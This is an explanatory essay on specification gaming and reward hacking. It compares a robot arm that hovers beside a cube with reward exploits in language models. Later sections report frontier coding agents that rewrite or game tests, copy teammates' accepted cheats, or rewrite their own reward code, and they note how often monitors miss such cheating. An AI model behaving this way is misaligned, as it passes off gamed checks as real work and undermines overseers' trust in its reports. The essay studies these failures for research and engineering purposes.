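This also makes hovering one of the easiest of these failures to notice. A designer who records the success rate sees it stay at zero. With the moved table, by contrast, the block was at its target, so the task's own test counted a success. The people judging the hand also counted successes, and Feldt's software had a perfect score. Krcah noticed the falling creatures by watching them, and Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good too soon. A success rate that jumps to nearly 100% early in training is therefore a reason to watch the videos, as is a rate of zero.

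### When hovering counts as gaming

Hovering is the same kind of failure as the boat's when it earns more reward than grasping. In both cases, the designer rewarded something that normally happens on the way to success, and the agent could keep collecting that reward as long as it didn't finish.

When a grasp would earn more, hovering is an ordinary failure to learn. One way to distinguish this from specification gaming is to imagine a perfect learner, which always finds the behaviour with the highest return. In CoastRunners, it would not finish the race in the normal way, because circling scores more. In the cube task, it would not lift the cube promptly with a success bonus of 10, but it would lift it with a bonus of 200.

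The specification does cause the hovering, because the designer chose a proximity reward under which clumsy attempts lose reward, and Krakovna and colleagues include auxiliary rewards in the task specification. But with a bonus of 200, hovering earns only half as much as a prompt lift. The hovering arm is therefore doing poorly even by the literal objective, so their definition of gaming does not cover it.

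A broader definition would also include far too many cases. A walking robot that stands still because every early step makes it fall would count as gaming its reward, and so would almost any agent that settles at a mediocre return. The narrower definition separates reward gaming from this kind of failure, which needs a different fix.

By this standard, some of the list's entries are doubtful. In the game Elevator Action, an agent learned to stay on the first floor and kill the first enemy over and over for "a small amount of reward". If playing on would have earned more, the agent was stuck in a local optimum, and Krakovna's rule would exclude the entry. The entry doesn't include the score for playing on. Few entries include such a comparison, though the boat example has one.

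The same uncertainty applies to the flipped brick, since Popov and colleagues do not say what the agent could have earned by doing something else. Their agent that held its brick and never stacked it was probably failing to learn, since stacking would usually have earned more.

In some classic cases, it is unclear whether anything went wrong. One entry describes a robot arm whose gripper the experimenters had deliberately disabled. The arm found a way to hit a box so that the impact forced the gripper open. This was a loophole if the experimenters wanted to see what the arm could do without a gripper, but an ingenious solution if they only wanted it to handle the box. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. With hovering, the designer's wishes are seldom in doubt, and the open question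 is how much reward a grasp would have earned.

### How much the list proves

Krakovna's list is a poor guide to how often specification gaming happens, because people chose the cases for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues say that they used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. At least 14 of the 62 entries on Krakovna's list trace back to their paper.

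Hovering has no entry of its own in the list, perhaps because an arm that stops beside a cube doesn't surprise anyone who has trained a grasping agent. A reader who knew specification gaming only from the list might expect elaborate tricks and overlook hovering, which is one of the most common problems in grasping.

Selection also keeps many failures out of the record, because researchers usually treat them as obstacles, fix them and publish the experiment that finally worked. Lehman and colleagues say most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth. There have therefore been far more failures than entries, but nobody knows how many more.

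The quality of the sources varies as well. The people who trained the boat agent reported its behavior and score themselves. Other entries have weaker sources. The report of a vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards comes from a tweet, and the report of an image classifier that worked out the labels from where files sat on a hard drive comes from a web forum comment. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent made a key reappear, but according to the list, the supposed bug may be an intended feature of the game. Details also change in retelling, as they did with the boat's score and the flipped brick.

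Even an accurate entry omits how many training runs produced the behaviour and how many similar rewards caused no trouble, so readers can't work out a rate from it. Lehman and colleagues write that the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers is probably by exposing a gap between what they meant to select for and what they did select for. They know the field well, but they give no count to support this impression.

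A common reply is that one example can show a failure is possible, however often it happens. The boat alone refutes the belief that competent engineers can't write a reasonable-looking reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Krakovna has added that the number of cases matters too. People shown one example tend to answer that the designer should simply have closed that loophole, but after 50 examples it is harder to believe that designers will think of every loophole in advance.

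The reply is correct, but it supports only some of the conclusions that people draw from the list. Krakovna and colleagues write that the list demonstrates both "the magnitude of the problem" and how many ways there are to game an objective. It demonstrates the second very well, but a collection of failures cannot establish how often gaming occurs or how much harm it does, and the magnitude of the problem depends on both. An existence proof also needs at least one case that is certainly true, so the well-documented boat case is better evidence here than a dozen anecdotes.

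Someone about to train a robot arm needs only a rough idea of how often a reward favors hovering over grasping. Suppose checking for this fault takes an hour, and an arm that hovers wastes 40 hours of work. The check saves time overall if it catches the fault in more than one reward in 40, so it is worth doing whether the true rate is one in five or one in twenty.

Larger collections of examples don't show how common reward hacking is. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a 2026 post about AI agents in everyday use, reports more than three thousand examples. It uses the term broadly, to include agents that override their permissions to get a task done and agents that produce work that only looks finished. The post doesn't give the total number of tasks that people gave such agents, so three thousand cases could be a large or a tiny share of them.

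Researchers can measure a rate if they decide in advance which attempts to count. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gathers several such measurements for language models. In one, Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of software problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The figure applies only to those problems and depends on the reviewing model's judgement, but researchers can change the test and repeat the measurement to see whether the rate falls.

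The drawer experiments described earlier did the same for a robot, counting how often it opened the wrong drawer before and after training. A researcher could make a similar count for hovering without training anything. Many reward functions for grasping are public, along with their time limits and termination rules, so the researcher could run the break-even calculation on each and report how many reward waiting beside the object more than picking it up.

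## Whether more capable agents hover less or exploit more

Counting the published rewards that favour hovering would not show how many agents hover, because that also depends on how well the agents learn. Better learning could raise or lower that number. An arm that hovers because it never discovered the grasp should stop once it explores better, but an arm whose reward favours hovering should hover more reliably, because a better learner gets closer to the highest return.

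Krakovna and colleagues expect exploitation to become the larger problem. They argue that if a specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer wanted, while a poorer one may miss that solution and end up closer to the intended behaviour. Writing correct rewards would then matter more as algorithms improve.

### What a better learner would do with the cube

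The cube task shows both effects. The returns below are undiscounted, with success ending the episode.

| Behaviour | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Hover until time runs out | 112 | 112 |
| Lift at step 40 | 34 | 224 |
| Hover, then lift on the last step | 122 | 312 |

With a bonus of 200, an agent that hovers has failed to learn to lift the cube, and a somewhat more capable one lifts it. An even more capable agent, if it can observe the time remaining, waits beside the cube for 14 seconds and lifts it at the last moment. Its success rate is 100%, so a designer would notice the delay only by recording how long the agent takes to lift the cube. A discount factor of 0.99 removes the incentive to wait with a bonus of 200 but not with a bonus of 10.

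Staying near a cube is so easy to learn that weak agents already do it, so plain hovering has little room to become more common as agents grow more capable. Krakovna and colleagues' argument applies better to exploits that are hard to find, such as the last-moment lift.

### Better exploration frees stuck agents

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents that stopped attempting their task, much like an arm that has learned not to touch the cube. The agents had to follow a hidden path, and one version of the reward subtracted 1/128 for every step off it. This penalty did not change the best policy, but the success rate fell to zero with every type of network. The agents stayed where they could reliably avoid the penalty until their 128 steps ran out.

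Two methods that reward exploration restored success rates to 0.55–0.60 for two of the network types, about the same as without the per-step penalty. One method's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other's only 0.3 times, yet one network type recovered equally well with both. The bonuses evidently helped more by encouraging exploration than by offsetting the penalty.

A large success bonus does not help an agent that never reaches the target. In a maze described in *HG2P* (2024), the reward was the negative distance to the target, plus 200 for reaching it. A wall blocked the direct route, and in one run out of five the agent explored too little and stayed trapped.

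Larger networks can help too. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) used networks with up to 1,024 layers, instead of the usual two to five. Performance on simulated movement and manipulation tasks improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the agents learned new kinds of behaviour. The agents learned to reach target states without any designed reward, so the experiment could not show whether deeper networks also exploit a faulty reward.

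### Larger agents with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the main early test of exploitation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a road, setting social distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more faulty substitutes, called proxies. They then trained agents on a proxy and measured the true reward.

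They varied capability mainly through network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
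| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

The case closest to hovering involves a car waiting to join a highway. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and all 21 travel at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stays on the ramp and the others travel at 30, the average across all 21 is 28.6, even though one car never arrives.

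Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More frequent infection testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that this rise and fall is likely across a wide range of environments and faulty rewards.

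The results support the argument of Krakovna and colleagues, but the researchers chose the faults, so five cases out of nine doesn't show how often exploitation grows with capability in general. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. For example, the larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar and counted as worse only because the treatment cost more. None of the settings involved grasping.

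The abrupt changes are worrying because a designer who tests small agents may see no sign of trouble. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing would score 50%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Tests since 2022

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reproduced reward hacking in the traffic, pandemic and insulin settings. This confirms that agents can exploit those rewards, but it doesn't show whether larger agents exploit them more.

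A closer test found the opposite, that larger models exploited a faulty reward less often. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One faulty reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The share of responses that a much larger model judged to be exploiting this reward fell from 42.6% for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, to 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3% for the largest, with 32 billion.

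After reinforcement learning with the faulty reward, even the largest model gave a worse response than before in 54.9% of comparisons. A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer reduced the exploitation rate to 11.9% at the same size.

A second experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that results on capability conflict because "more capable" can mean either a larger model, which is better able to do the real task, or a stronger optimiser, which is better at increasing whatever the reward measures. They gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response, and compared three learning algorithms. On the smallest model, the algorithm that raised the reward fastest had an exploitation rate of about 67%, and the slowest about 50%.

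The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports another comparison that points to training rather than size. On one set of tool-use tasks, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such rates, because models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

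Abrupt changes have also appeared in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for reward hacking in one coding environment. However, such changes may be more predictable than Pan and colleagues feared. *SimHack* (2026) simulates training in advance to estimate when hacking will become detectable. Its predictions held for other model sizes and learning rates, and correctly ranked training set-ups by how soon they would show hacking.

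### Language models that keep adding steps

The closest parallel to hovering in language models comes from rewarding each step of a solution. A model solving a mathematics problem is usually rewarded only for the right answer, so rewards are sparse. A *process reward model*, a network trained to score each step, can provide more frequent rewards. If training adds up these scores, a long unfinished solution can score higher than a shorter finished one.

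Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a score of at most 1 for each step. Six extra steps that each score 0.9 add 5.4 to the reward, more than the correct answer does. Ending the solution stops the step rewards, just as lifting the cube does when success ends the episode.

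The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the sensible opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later ones such as "Step nothing" scored only 0.13, but that still added to the total. The return reached 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps.

A model can write useless steps and still answer correctly, just as an arm can hover and then lift the object. In practice, though, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell below what it was before training.

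| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Answer plus the sum of step scores | 11.16% |
| Answer plus clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Answer plus score differences | 30.68% |
| Answer plus clipped differences | 31.44% |

The figure of 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance later got even worse.

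Clipping, one of two remedies Gao and colleagues tried, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn zero reward and bad steps earn negative reward, so extra steps cannot raise the return. This is similar to the fixed penalty per step in the cube task.

The other remedy, which they call Delta, rewards differences:

reward for a step = its score − the next step's score

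The last step before the answer keeps its full score, and the answer earns only the success reward. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9, which is the score of the first step and would stay the same with a hundred more steps.

Delta's rewards telescope when summed, as in potential-based shaping, but the subtraction runs in the opposite direction. Under potential-based shaping, an extra step gains nothing overall. Delta subtracts a new step's score from the previous step's reward, and the algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. The subtraction therefore doesn't count against the new step, so writing one more step that scores 0.9 and then answering looks 0.9 better than answering at once.

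This advantage does not grow with the number of steps, but it still slightly favours delaying the answer. Clipping the scores first removes the advantage, because no step then scores above zero. The combination also gave the best result in the table, but it beat rewarding the answer alone by less than one percentage point, so the remedies mainly stopped the step scores from doing harm.

### Rewarding the worst step

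Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores can also teach a model "only thinking, not solving". Their process reward model gave good scores to general remarks about approaching a problem and negative scores to mistakes in the working. Suppose three opening remarks score 0.5 each and six steps of faulty working score −0.3 each. Stopping after the remarks earns 1.5, while going on to attempt the solution brings the total to −0.3. As with the clumsy arm, an agent that isn't yet good enough at the task scores higher by not attempting it.

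When step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. Cheng and colleagues instead made the value of a solution depend on its lowest-scoring step, so padding it with more good steps doesn't raise its value. Training with this rule raised the average to 49.3 without using any correct answers.

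The rule removes the reward for adding steps but adds none for finishing, so a single good remark has as high a minimum score as a complete solution. After about 270 updates, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or write nothing, and the process reward model scored these replies highly because it could not detect that nothing would follow.

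Like potential-based shaping, the rule needs a separate reward for success. Cheng and colleagues added one by checking answers on a tenth of the problems. Training became stable, and the average score across five benchmarks rose to 53.3, compared with 48.3 when they checked every answer and used no step scores. Almost all of the difference came from one benchmark, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0, while the averages on the other four were 46.0 and 45.3. The evidence that a few checked answers prevent the collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that step scores produce a better model.

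### Cheating by frontier models

Recent work on the strongest language models mostly studies programming, where an agent can pass a test without doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the instructions. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

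Vaid did not train these agents, so, unlike with a hovering arm, no reward accumulated and there is no break-even bonus to calculate. The same model cheated or followed the rule depending on what it had just read. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not told this. Neither group had seen any teammate's work. A hovering arm has no written instruction to break, and it hovers because of its training or its simulator.

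In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models programming tasks after changing the tests so that no honest solution could pass. More capable models generally cheated more, and the best performer, GPT-5, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. But the newer Claude models in the comparison cheated less than an older one.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *SpecBench*. They asked agents to build large programs, gave them tests of individual features, and withheld other tests that combined the features. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and hidden tests.

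The benchmarks' designs explain much of the disagreement. In ImpossibleBench, skill can raise the pass rate only through cheating, whereas in SpecBench a skilled agent can pass both the visible and hidden tests honestly. SpecBench also counts any gap between the two results as reward hacking, though an agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just have written a poor program. The same distinction applies to a grasping arm, which may be exploiting its reward or may have failed to learn.

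In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested how the difficulty of solving a task honestly affects cheating. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models first tried to cheat and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and finally learned to cheat successfully. On easier problems, one model never returned to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions the models could learn from, cheating returned sooner.

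*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that most of five frontier models cheated more as tasks became harder. A more capable model may therefore cheat less on today's tasks but more on the harder ones people then give it. For a robot arm, this applies when an honest grasp earns at least as much reward as the exploit. If hovering earns more than any grasp, getting better at grasping does not remove the incentive to hover.

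### Ordinary engineering errors

A sceptic can reply that these are ordinary bugs. Engineers see the arm hover, correct the reward or the simulator, and train it again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue" and lists it alongside simulator and sensor faults, with a check for each.

Many of the failures found in language models also have simple remedies. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model permission to change the tests is generally easier than their own method. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% by letting it stop and report a problem. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also made honest work harder.

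Experiments that produce more alarming behaviour often use artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes one in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward code less than 1% of the time. According to the review, further training did not eliminate the behaviour, and it is uncertain whether models would do this under natural conditions.

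The sceptic is right about hovering, which is easy to notice, but the argument is weaker for tasks where failure looks like success. Every agent in SpecBench could pass nearly all the visible tests, even one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had only memorised the test inputs. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

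Automatic monitors have the same difficulty. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on simple programming problems but only 42–65% on larger projects. Catching a cheat also may not stop other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though that cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

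Robots that learn from camera images could face a similar problem, as the wrong-drawer experiment showed when its success and failure rates rose together. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, researchers have hardly begun to measure how far a robot can optimise a learned reward before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. The survey proposes testing each saved policy against a panel of other reward models. A policy that has improved at the task should score well across the panel, but one that has learned to exploit a flaw in its own reward model should do so only if the other models share the flaw.
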